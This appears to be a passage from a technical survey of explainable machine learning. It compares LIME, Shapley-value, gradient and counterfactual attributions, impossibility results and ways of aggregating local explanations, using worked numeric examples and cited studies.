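Zhu and Apley give a related example from the history of scurvy. A model that predicts scurvy from how much citrus sailors consume would rightly show citrus as important. But sailors who drank boiled citrus juice still fell ill, because boiling destroys the vitamin C that prevents the disease. No analysis of the model could have revealed this, since vitamin C was not one of its features. Discovering the cause would have taken better data or an experiment.

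Low importance is equally weak evidence that a feature does not matter. When two features carry the same information, training may produce a model that relies on either one, and the importances describe only that model. For example, an official who consulted Singh and Castillo's 78 scoring formulas for Catalan prisons could get quite different answers about which facts best predict a return to prison.

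### What remains open about a single case

An accurate global summary of the right model need not be true of any single case. The partial dependence of x₁ in the product model is 0, but the model never returns 0. The permutation importance is 2, but shuffling raises the squared error of a case by either 0 or 4. Britton describes a model of bicycle rentals in which warmer weather increases the predicted number of riders. That can be true on average even if temperature doesn't affect the prediction on days of pouring rain. Similarly, a bank might show that higher income usually raises the credit score it assigns, but a refused applicant could not infer from this whether a higher income would have changed the decision.

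An ICE curve follows one applicant but varies only one feature. For a case with x₁ = +1 and x₂ = +1, changing either feature alone flips the output. The two curves show that each feature was necessary for the result, but they don't give a rule for dividing the credit between them. Shapley values are one attempt at such a rule.

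## What does a local explanation show about a single decision?

Shapley values are one type of feature attribution, which describes a single output by giving each feature a number. Depending on the method, the number may be the slope of the output at that input, a coefficient in a simple model fitted near that input, or a share of the difference between this output and a reference output. Counterfactual explanations instead give a change to the input that would have changed the decision.

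### Gradients and LIME

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂x_j. Each one is the rate at which the output changes when feature j changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example of what the gradient can miss. Their model has one input, x, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero because a small change in x doesn't affect the output, but setting x to 0 would lower the output to 0.

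LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) looks at a wider neighbourhood. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Describe the case in terms a person can read. For a text, this could be a list of the words it contains.
2. Make many altered copies, for instance by deleting words at random.
3. Run the model f on every copy.
4. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case x and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
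5. Fit a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few features, by minimising Σ π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]², and report its coefficients.

The simple model g is a local surrogate, and its coefficients depend on the width σ. In the product example, f = x₁x₂ and each feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Suppose an analyst explains the case (+1, +1) using all four possible inputs. The case itself has weight 1. If an input with one feature flipped has weight a, which depends on σ, the input with both flipped has weight a², and the best-fitting formula gives each feature a coefficient of (1 − a)/(1 + a). This coefficient is 0 when all four inputs count equally, as in the global linear surrogate. It is 0.5 when a = 1/3 and approaches 1 as a approaches 0. The analyst cannot justify choosing one width over another from the model alone.

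Ribeiro and colleagues recommend telling the user how well g fits, because no linear formula is faithful where the model bends sharply. With a = 1/3, the formula explains only 40 percent of the weighted variation in the product.

LIME can still help find faults that an accuracy score does not show. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94 percent of held-out posts, but for one post the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. Here the explanation only needed to give a developer reason to suspect these words, because the developer could then check by deleting them and running the classifier again.

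### Shapley values, step by step

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. To apply it to a model, one treats the features as players and divides up the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. This requires a value function v(S), which gives the average output when the features in a set S have the values they have in this case and the others vary. With d features, the Shapley value of feature j is

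φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j. The second bracket is what j adds once the features in S are known. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

For the product example at (+1, +1), four values of v are enough:

- With neither feature known, the average output is 0.
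- With only x₁ known, the output is +1 or −1 equally often, depending on x₂, so the average is again 0.
- With only x₂ known, the average is 0 for the same reason.
- With both known, the output is 1.

| Order of revealing | Added by x₁ | Added by x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each feature gets a share of 0.5, and the two shares add up to the difference between the output, 1, and the average output, 0. Flipping x₁ changes the output by 2, so the 0.5 share does not measure the effect of changing x₁.

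SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is the family of methods that computes Shapley values for models. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) show that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three properties. First, the numbers and the average output must sum to the model's output. Second, a feature that is missing from the case must get zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its number must not fall. Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if a particular set of weights replaces its distance weights. This helps with computation, because 20 features have more than a million subsets, so software usually works from a sample of them.

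The theorem takes v as given, and two choices of v are common. Marginal (or interventional) Shapley values draw the unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones, whereas conditional values draw them only from cases that match the known ones. Suppose f = x₁ and a second feature x₂ always equals x₁. At (+1, +1), the marginal values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The conditional values are 0.5 each, because knowing x₂ is enough to know the output, even though f never uses it.

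Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and treated the marginal one as an approximation for independent features, but the widely used software package *shap* computes the marginal one. *shapr* (2025), which describes a rival package, warns that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on each other. Like permutation importance, marginal values also require the model's output for combinations of feature values that may never occur. The marginal version is still better for an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses a feature, because the conditional version can give credit to a feature the model ignores.

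### The baseline

Every Shapley value compares the case with something, and changing that baseline can change the answer completely. The average over all four inputs in the product example hides four separate comparisons:

| Baseline | Output there | Share of x₁ at (+1, +1) | Share of x₂ at (+1, +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, +1) | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| (+1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| (+1, +1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
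| All four, averaged | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No single comparison gives 0.5. In the comparison with (−1, +1), the whole difference is due to x₁, and in the comparison with (−1, −1), there is no difference to explain.

Changing the baseline can also reverse the sign of a feature's contribution. Lundberg and Lee note that in a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature j is its coefficient times x_j minus its average. Suppose a lender's score rises by 0.01 for every £1,000 of income, and a refused applicant earns £40,000. Income contributes +0.05 to the score if the baseline is all applicants, who earn £35,000 on average, but −0.20 if the baseline is approved applicants, who earn £60,000 on average. An applicant who asks why other people got the loan needs the second comparison. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) draws its baseline in this way, from cases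 that would have received the other decision.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, uses a single baseline x′ and averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to the case x:

IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, software adds up the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. In the example where the output levels off at 1, the line from 0 to 2 includes the part where the output rises, so x gets an attribution of 1 instead of 0. The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′).

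Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for pictures. A black pixel gets zero attribution however the model uses it, because x_j − x′_j is zero. The method therefore cannot attribute any of the prediction to the black parts of an object.

Even with the same baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can differ. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the case. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. They had also argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain requirements, but others found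 counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives corrected versions of the argument, which show that the method is unique if one accepts a particular list of axioms.

### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining a decision by describing what would have changed it. They had European data-protection law in mind. In their example, a bank tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement, software looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would change the decision.

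Which change is smallest depends on how one weighs, say, a year of age against £1,000 of income. Several changes may also tie for smallest. If a positive output means approval, the case (+1, +1) in the product example has two equally close counterfactuals, one for each feature. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several varied counterfactuals, and prefer changes they could make.

A counterfactual needs no baseline, and anyone with access to the model can check it, but it describes only one other input. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old applicant with $4,000 in the bank who learns that she would have got the loan with $14,000. She saves for two years and applies again, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being 34 would make no difference.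 Neither assumption follows from the counterfactual. In a random forest plotted in the paper, moving further in the recommended direction leads to refusal again.

Their remedy is an explanation card, on which the lender states when the advice holds. On one card, for a decision tree trained on German credit records, the lender advises the applicant to raise her savings to 100 Deutschmarks. Saving more would also work, provided she does not open a checking account, but a change of job might alter the decision.

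### Why a positive attribution need not mean that more is better

The refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. An attribution for income doesn't answer that question, as a model with a single feature can show. Suppose the model's score rises steadily from 0 at an income of £0 to 1 at £50,000, then falls steadily back to 0 at £100,000. If applicants' incomes are spread evenly across this range, the average score is 0.5.

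An applicant with an income of 60 scores 0.8, which is 0.3 above the average. Income is the model's only feature, so any method whose attributions add up to the difference from the average must give it +0.3. But at an income of 61 the score drops to 0.78. An applicant with an income of 40 also scores 0.8 and gets +0.3, although in this case more income would raise the score. At incomes of 25 and 75 the attribution is zero, even though the score changes as fast there as anywhere else.

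If the whole curve is shifted 20 to the right, with the part that runs off the end reappearing at the start, the peak is at 70, but the average is still 0.5 and the score at 60 is still 0.8. The attribution at 60 is therefore still +0.3, but with this model more income raises the score. Nobody who sees only the attribution can tell which of the two models the lender uses.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such pairs exist for a wide range of models and for any method with two properties:

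- Completeness means that the attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline.
- Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), then feature j gets the attribution that the method would give it for f_j alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Bilodeau and colleagues then treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user knows the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near x, for example that its output rises as feature j increases within a distance δ, or that it falls. A rule h converts the attribution into a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the first hypothesis among all models for which it is true. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it among all models for which the second is true.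 The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin, fair or biased, achieves equality, so the attribution cannot guarantee anything better than guessing.

The proof generalises the trick of sliding the curve. For any behaviour near x and any number φ, one can build a model that behaves that way near x, then adjust its output elsewhere until the average makes the attribution of feature j equal to φ. A model that rises near x and one that falls there can therefore have the same attribution. The rule rejects the first hypothesis with the same probability p for both, so its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

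This assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of x, which is true if even one training case does. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes the constructed ones, which can follow any chosen behaviour near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such models.

The theorem has limits. In a linear model, most attribution methods recover the behaviour correctly. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient is reliable, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still fail because they depend on the model's outputs far from the input. The theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity, as SHAP does, does not help a method answer questions about what would happen if a feature changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) summarises it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy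 a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

A defender's main reply is that the theorem concerns the worst case. Training does not select models for misleading attributions, so attributions might be more reliable for the models organisations actually use. Bilodeau and colleagues have a partial answer for a family of very simple models, axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the baseline, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time but less than half the time, so in this family the attribution's sign is a somewhat better guide to the slope's sign than a coin toss.

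### Tests on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues tested attributions on trained models, using five tabular datasets (on wine, credit, chess, proteins and the age of shellfish) and three datasets of small images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and explained 20 test cases per network. To measure how the output actually depended on a feature, they moved that feature up and down by as much as 10 percent of its range and recorded the outputs. They checked whether the attribution predicted which direction raised the output, and whether its size predicted unusual sensitivity to the feature.

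SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. For Integrated Gradients, an all-zero baseline was generally worse than one with every feature at its minimum, but both were often close to chance. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. Each image feature was a single pixel, and few people need to know what happens when one pixel gets slightly brighter, so the tabular results matter more to a loan applicant.

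Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then putting it to the model directly. In the income example, a single run of the model at 61 settles the matter. They also calculate how many runs are needed to find out whether a model responds to a feature at all. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input, and the user wants to detect any response larger than ε within a distance δ. Then n runs at random points never raise a false alarm, and they detect a real response with a probability of at least

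1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give 92 percent. But for ten features that may matter only in combination, such as ten pixels of a watermark, getting above 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 runs. The calculation also requires a value for L, which a user of a large network may not know. Direct queries therefore work best for narrow questions, and an ICE curve is one way to ask such a question about a single feature.

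### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same output, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees worried about differences in the top features, their order and their signs, but paid little attention to the exact numbers, which different methods express on different scales.

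Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Three stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a set of features chosen by the user, one by rank correlation and the other pair by pair. If one explanation ranks income, debt and age as the top three features, in that order, and another ranks debt, income and savings, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0.

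They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs agreed on the rank and sign of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were regions of the picture, but the correlation was 0.001 for two gradient-based methods when the features were single pixels.

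In a separate survey, 14 people said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them followed personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five described no way of resolving the conflict, and two used a measure of fidelity. When participants chose between conflicting explanations in the survey, about a third of their reasons were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Intuition is a risky criterion, because when a faulty model relies on "Posting", an accurate explanation will highlight that word and look wrong.

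In some of these conflicts, both attributions are correct. At an income of 60, for example, the gradient of the score is −0.02 and the SHAP value is +0.3, which counts as a disagreement about sign. Krishna and colleagues found the same kind of split among the gradient-based methods. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Sarpong and Commey think the question of which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed. They want researchers to report the choices behind each attribution, including the baseline and how the method altered the input. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) shows how much such choices alone can change an attribution for a model that detects floods in radar images.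 *GRANITE* (2026) instead searches for regions of the input space where different methods agree.

Attributions can also differ between models that make the same prediction for the same case. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of such models. Across 20 datasets, 77 percent of the pairs differed in at least one of the top three features, and 8 percent had none in common. In census data, sex was sometimes among the top three for a logistic regression but not for a model built from decision trees, so an auditor could suspect discrimination in one and not in the other. The 77 percent figure counts a pair even if only one feature differs, but one feature could still change the reason that a lender gives a customer.

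*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that some of this instability is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. Retraining can shift a model's reliance from one of two such features to the other, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them. The ranking can stay stable only if it leaves the two features unranked relative to each other.

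### Narrower questions

Critics and defenders of attribution are often asking different questions. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) object in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that popular methods give importance to features that are independent of the target. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus interference, and a second records only the interference. A good model of the signal subtracts the second reading from the first, so SHAP will credit both sensors. This would mislead a scientist looking for what is related to the signal, but it is accurate for an engineer who wants to know which sensors the model needs.

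*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which exact SHAP scores are misleading about which features are relevant to a prediction, even in models whose output never jumps. Some researchers keep the Shapley formula but change its input. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, attribute such flaws in the current scores to the value function and propose a new one.

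*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) responds to the impossibility theorems. It replaces the baseline with small random changes around the case and measures how much the output's variance falls once a feature's value is known. Outputs far from the case therefore affect the attribution much less. In the income example, the method would detect that the score is sensitive to income at 60. But variance does not depend on whether the score is rising or falling, so the method would give the same attribution at 40, and the applicant would still not know whether to earn more.

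Another option is to give up completeness, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider too restrictive in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025). They build attributions from very simple functions instead. One version reproduces partial dependence at the case's own value, so in the product example it would give both features zero, where Shapley values give each 0.5.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call a local explanation informative if it rules out patterns of predictions on other cases that the known prediction alone would allow. Without limits on the model's complexity, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth functions, and SHAP is uninformative for decision trees. All of them become informative when the model is simple enough, for example if the trees are shallow or the function cannot change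 quickly. This negative result is broader than Bilodeau and colleagues' because it includes gradients, but the paper also identifies the extra information that would make an explanation useful.

The explanation cards are meant to supply that information for SHAP. In an example about heart disease, a doctor learns that age contributes −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and sees that the SHAP value for age is higher among older patients. If the model is additive, a sum of separate functions of each feature, the doctor can correctly conclude that it would give this patient a higher risk at 53. Otherwise the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, may also change with age, and in one case that Günther and colleagues plot, the predicted risk falls as the patient gets older.

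The card therefore shows the SHAP values for the 50 most similar patients, and the largest and smallest changes in prediction when the software varies age in each of their records. If these two changes are close together, the doctor can use the plot to estimate how age affects the prediction for patients like this one. Otherwise, the card includes a warning not to read the plot that way.

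## Can local explanations be added up into a global one?

Users of SHAP who want a wider view than the 50 similar patients on an explanation card usually average over every case they have. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles* is a typical example from September 2026: in *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), researchers computed SHAP values for every case in the test set, dropped the signs and averaged the results to rank the features. If φ_ij is the SHAP value of feature j in case i, and there are m cases, the score is

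I_j = (1/m) Σ |φ_ij|

### What averaging removes

In the product model, f = x₁x₂, the two features always share the output equally.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average without signs | | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

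The signed average hides the effect completely. SHAP values measure departures from the average output, so with independent features they always average to zero over the population. Averaging their absolute values shows the effect but not its direction. The models x₁x₂, −x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 all give both features a score of 0.5, although raising x₁ always raises the output in the last model and does so only half the time in the other two.

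*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) measures this loss on features inside a language model, internal patterns that researchers can switch off one at a time. On 100 sentences, each sentence's own SHAP values predicted more accurately than averaged values which way the output would move when a feature was switched off. They also seemed to rank features by importance better, but that advantage disappeared when the comparison included only features active in the sentence.

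SAGE, which Sarpong and Commey describe, skips the local step. It applies the Shapley formula to the model's error over the whole population, so each feature's share is the part of the model's performance due to that feature. In the product model, each feature gets half. Sarpong and Commey also repeat a warning from earlier research that a Shapley score alone does not show which features an analyst can do without.

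### A score of zero for a feature the model uses

Many scientists discard features with low averaged SHAP values. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) give a counterexample showing that this can be unsafe. Their data lie on a ring in the plane, and the function clearly changes with the first feature around the ring, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point.

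A version with four points is small enough to check by hand. Suppose f = x₁(1 − 4x₂²), and the only real cases, all equally common, are the four without brackets:

| | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = +1 | (−3) | 1 | (−3) |
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | (0) | 0 |
| x₁ = −1 | (3) | −1 | (3) |

In every real case the output equals x₁. To explain the case (+1, 0), marginal SHAP draws the unknown features from all four real cases. Each feature is 0 in two of them, +1 in one and −1 in one. With only x₁ = +1 known, the average output is ¼(−3) + ½(1) + ¼(−3) = −1. The overall average is 0, so revealing x₁ first lowers the average by 1. With x₂ = 0 already known, the average is 0 and revealing x₁ raises it by 1. The two contributions cancel. They also cancel in the other three cases, so SHAP attributes any difference from the overall average to x₂. The averaged scores are 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for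 x₂, so an analyst who kept only the top feature would keep x₂, even though x₁ alone determines the output in every real case.

The bracketed values cause this. No real case has them, but the method evaluates the model there, and a function's outputs away from the data can mask its behaviour on the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an optimisation routine to find such outputs for the ring, so their example shows that the practice has no general guarantee but leaves open how often an ordinary trained model would behave this way.

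Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing and averaging SHAP values, so that the average covers every combination the features could form. If a feature's SHAP value is zero at all of these combinations, the function does not depend on it at any of them. For scores that are merely small, suppose f lies between 0 and 1 and has d features. If the averaged score over the shuffled data is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature matches f with a mean squared error below

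d²ε

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation of Shapley values, with an extra term for sampling error. The bound holds even if the approximation is poor.

In the four-point version, shuffling raises the score of x₁ from 0 to 0.5 and leaves that of x₂ at 0.5, so a high score does not show that real cases need the feature. The bound is also loose. A constant output of 0.5 is always within a squared error of 0.25, so with 20 features the bound is useful only if ε is below 0.000625. The error is also an average over shuffled cases, many of which may be impossible, like the pregnant men in Hooker and Mentch's example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for choosing features, and they offer the shuffle to people who will use SHAP for this anyway.

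### Reporting direction as well as size

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, keep the usual ranking and add the information it lacks:

1. Rank the features by averaged absolute SHAP value and keep the top few.
2. Put the features and the model's outputs on a common scale, and fit a weighted sum of the features to the outputs.
3. Report each feature's coefficient, which gives a direction, with a confidence interval.
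4. Report the formula's fidelity, here the share of the variation in the outputs that it reproduces.
5. Refit the formula on resampled cases and report how far the coefficients move.

For the product model, the table would show an importance of 0.5 for each feature, coefficients of zero and a fidelity of zero. A reader would at least learn that neither feature affects the prediction in a single direction. Even without interactions, a feature can rank first in importance and have a coefficient of zero if the model penalises its very low and very high values equally.

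Kim and colleagues tested the table on random forests trained on seven datasets. For power plant output, every top feature had a clear direction and fidelity was 98 percent. For bicycle rentals, 36 percent of the top features had intervals that included zero, and fidelity was only 40 percent. For California house prices, fidelity was nearly 80 percent, but resampling changed the coefficients by an average of 65 percent of their overall size, compared with about 13 percent or less on the other datasets. A formula can thus fit well and still give directions that would change with another sample. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they don't account for the features having been selected using the same data.

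### A few local models in place of hundreds

Averaging is not the only way to combine local explanations. LIME and some other methods produce a small formula for each case, and that formula can make predictions for other cases too. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, noticed that many of these formulas are nearly interchangeable, so a few of them might stand in for all. Let g_i be the local formulas and ℓ the error in reproducing f. The coverage of a chosen set S is

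C(S) = share of cases x for which the smallest ℓ(g_i(x), f(x)), over all i in S, is at most ε

Finding the best set of a given size is a hard search problem, so the method starts with the formula that covers the most cases and repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining cases. The resulting set always covers at least 63 percent as many cases as the best possible set. Other versions of the method reduce the average error, or balance error and coverage. On several of the twelve datasets tested, five formulas reproduced the model about as well as 500 did. On simulated particle collisions, four formulas matched what physicists expect to distinguish one kind of particle jet from another.

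Two formulas, x₁ and −x₁, cover the product model completely. But coverage alone is a weak standard because the analyst can choose the best formula for each case after seeing the output. The constants +1 and −1 would also cover all four cases, and they explain nothing. A new case needs a rule for choosing a formula, and Seppäläinen and colleagues use the formula that belongs to the nearest training case. On census records, a single linear formula for everyone reproduced the model better on new cases than the full set of local formulas did, although the local formulas had done better on the training cases. The researchers say the method's main limitation is that it ignores where in the data each formula applies.

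### Splitting the input space

Regional explanations start with that question. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, split the data until the cases in each part respond to a feature in nearly the same way:

1. Draw an ICE curve of the chosen feature for every case, and shift each curve so that its average is zero.
2. At each value of the feature, add up the squared distances between the curves and their average. The total over all values is the heterogeneity of the group.
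3. Try every way of dividing the group in two by a threshold on another feature, and keep the division that leaves the least heterogeneity.
4. Repeat within each part until the improvement stops or a preset limit is reached.

In the product model, one split on x₂ is enough.

| Group | Average curve for x₁ | Heterogeneity |
|---|---|---|
| All four cases | flat at 0 | 8 |
| Cases with x₂ = +1 | rises from −1 to +1 | 0 |
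| Cases with x₂ = −1 | falls from +1 to −1 | 0 |

When heterogeneity within a region reaches zero, every case's curve has the same shape as the average curve, so the curves cannot cancel out as they did in the global plot. Britton's earlier method, VINE, clustered the curves and then generated rules to describe the clusters, so the rules could overlap.

REPID finds regions for one feature at a time, and another feature may need different regions. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduced REPID's successor, GADGET, which searches for regions that suit several features at once and also works with accumulated local effects and SHAP plots. On a modified version of Goldstein and colleagues' simulated data, GADGET found the feature that decides whether the curves rise or fall, and split on it at almost exactly the right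 value. On bicycle rental data, the effect of the hour looks different on working days and days off, which the single global curve hides.

If the analyst lets GADGET split on every feature involved in an interaction, enough splits will remove all the heterogeneity. That may produce far too many regions to read, and Herbinger and colleagues accept that users have to trade some accuracy for fewer regions. Searching one split at a time can also end the search too early. For the model x₁x₂x₃, splitting on x₂ alone leaves the curves for x₁ exactly as mixed as before, because their direction still depends on x₃. REPID would find no improvement and stop.

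*GRANITE* (2026) extends the idea by also searching for regions where features depend less on one another, since that dependence also makes attribution methods disagree. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) builds the regions into the model itself. The model adds up one curve per feature, and simple conditions on other features determine which curve applies. On 24 datasets, such models never did worse than models with a single fixed curve per feature. In a user study, 25 participants answered questions about a model more accurately from these curves than from the heatmaps that models with explicit pairwise terms require. The curves describe the model exactly because they are the model, but an organisation would have to replace its existing model to use them.

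Dividing the inputs into regions still requires choosing which feature to split on, and the data cannot settle that choice. Within the region x₂ = +1, the product model reduces to x₁. If the baseline comes from that region, SHAP gives x₁ all the credit and x₂ none, although flipping x₂ would still flip the output. Splitting on x₁ instead works just as well and gives x₂ all the credit.

### Which is harder to compute?

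People often start from local explanations because one decision seems easier to explain than a whole model. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, tested this for explanations with an exact definition. Suppose all features are yes-or-no facts. A set of features S is sufficient for an input x if fixing those features at their values in x guarantees the output, whatever the others are:

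f(x_S, z_rest) = f(x) for every input z

S is globally sufficient if this holds for every x as well, so that anyone who knows S can always work out the decision.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with high savings or a high income. For an applicant with both, either savings or income alone is sufficient to determine the decision. For an applicant with neither, only the two features together are sufficient. The global set must be sufficient for every applicant, so it must contain both features.

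A single decision can have a very large number of local sets. If a lender has 20 conditions and approves anyone who meets at least ten, an applicant who meets all 20 has 184,756 smallest sufficient sets, one for each choice of ten conditions. A global set with nothing superfluous in it is unique, provided that features can be combined freely. If inputs x and z agree on the features shared by two globally sufficient sets S and T, then some input w matches x on S and z on T. Then f(x) = f(w) because S is sufficient, and f(w) = f(z) because T is. The shared features alone therefore determine the output, so if neither set contains anything superfluous, S and T are the same. This argument fails if w is not a possible input. For example, if two features always match among real applicants, either one would do, and the global set is no longer unique.

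The table gives the difficulty of deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists.

| Model | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with a threshold | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

A polynomial-time method is one whose running time grows manageably with the size of the problem. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, no such method exists for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still.

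For a linear model, a local set is easier to find than a global one because each feature's contribution to a single input is known exactly, so a program can take the largest contributions first. It can't do this for a global set, which has to work for every combination of values. For a decision tree, the global set is easier. A program can check it by comparing pairs of leaves, whereas finding the smallest local set may require searching exponentially many candidates. Neural networks also have exponentially many local candidates, and checking even one is coNP-complete. The global set is unique, so a program can try removing features one at a time in any order and always end with the same set, though each step still requires a hard check.

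These are worst-case results, and whether a local explanation is easier to compute than a global one depends on the question being asked. Checking whether one feature is necessary to a neural network's decision takes polynomial time for a single input but is coNP-complete for all inputs. Counting how often a neural network's output stays the same when some features are fixed and the others vary is equally hard locally and globally.

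Bassan and colleagues also found an exact way to combine local facts into a global explanation. A feature belongs to the minimal global set if and only if changing it alone would flip the decision for at least one input. The global set is thus the union of such features over all inputs. The weakness of this method is that a single highly unusual input is enough to add a feature to the set.

### Allowing for some exceptions

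*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) relaxes the requirement that the features in an explanation guarantee the decision. The local relevance of a set of features K at an input x is the probability that a random input with the same values on K gets the same decision as x. The global relevance of K is defined as the average of its local relevance over all x.

They cite earlier results showing that the local problem, finding the best small set of features for one input, is intractable for neural networks and hard even for decision trees. They also cite later work by Bassan and others, which found that the local problem is hard even to approximate. For the global problem, a greedy search that adds one feature at a time comes within a constant factor of the smallest set when the inputs come from a fixed dataset.

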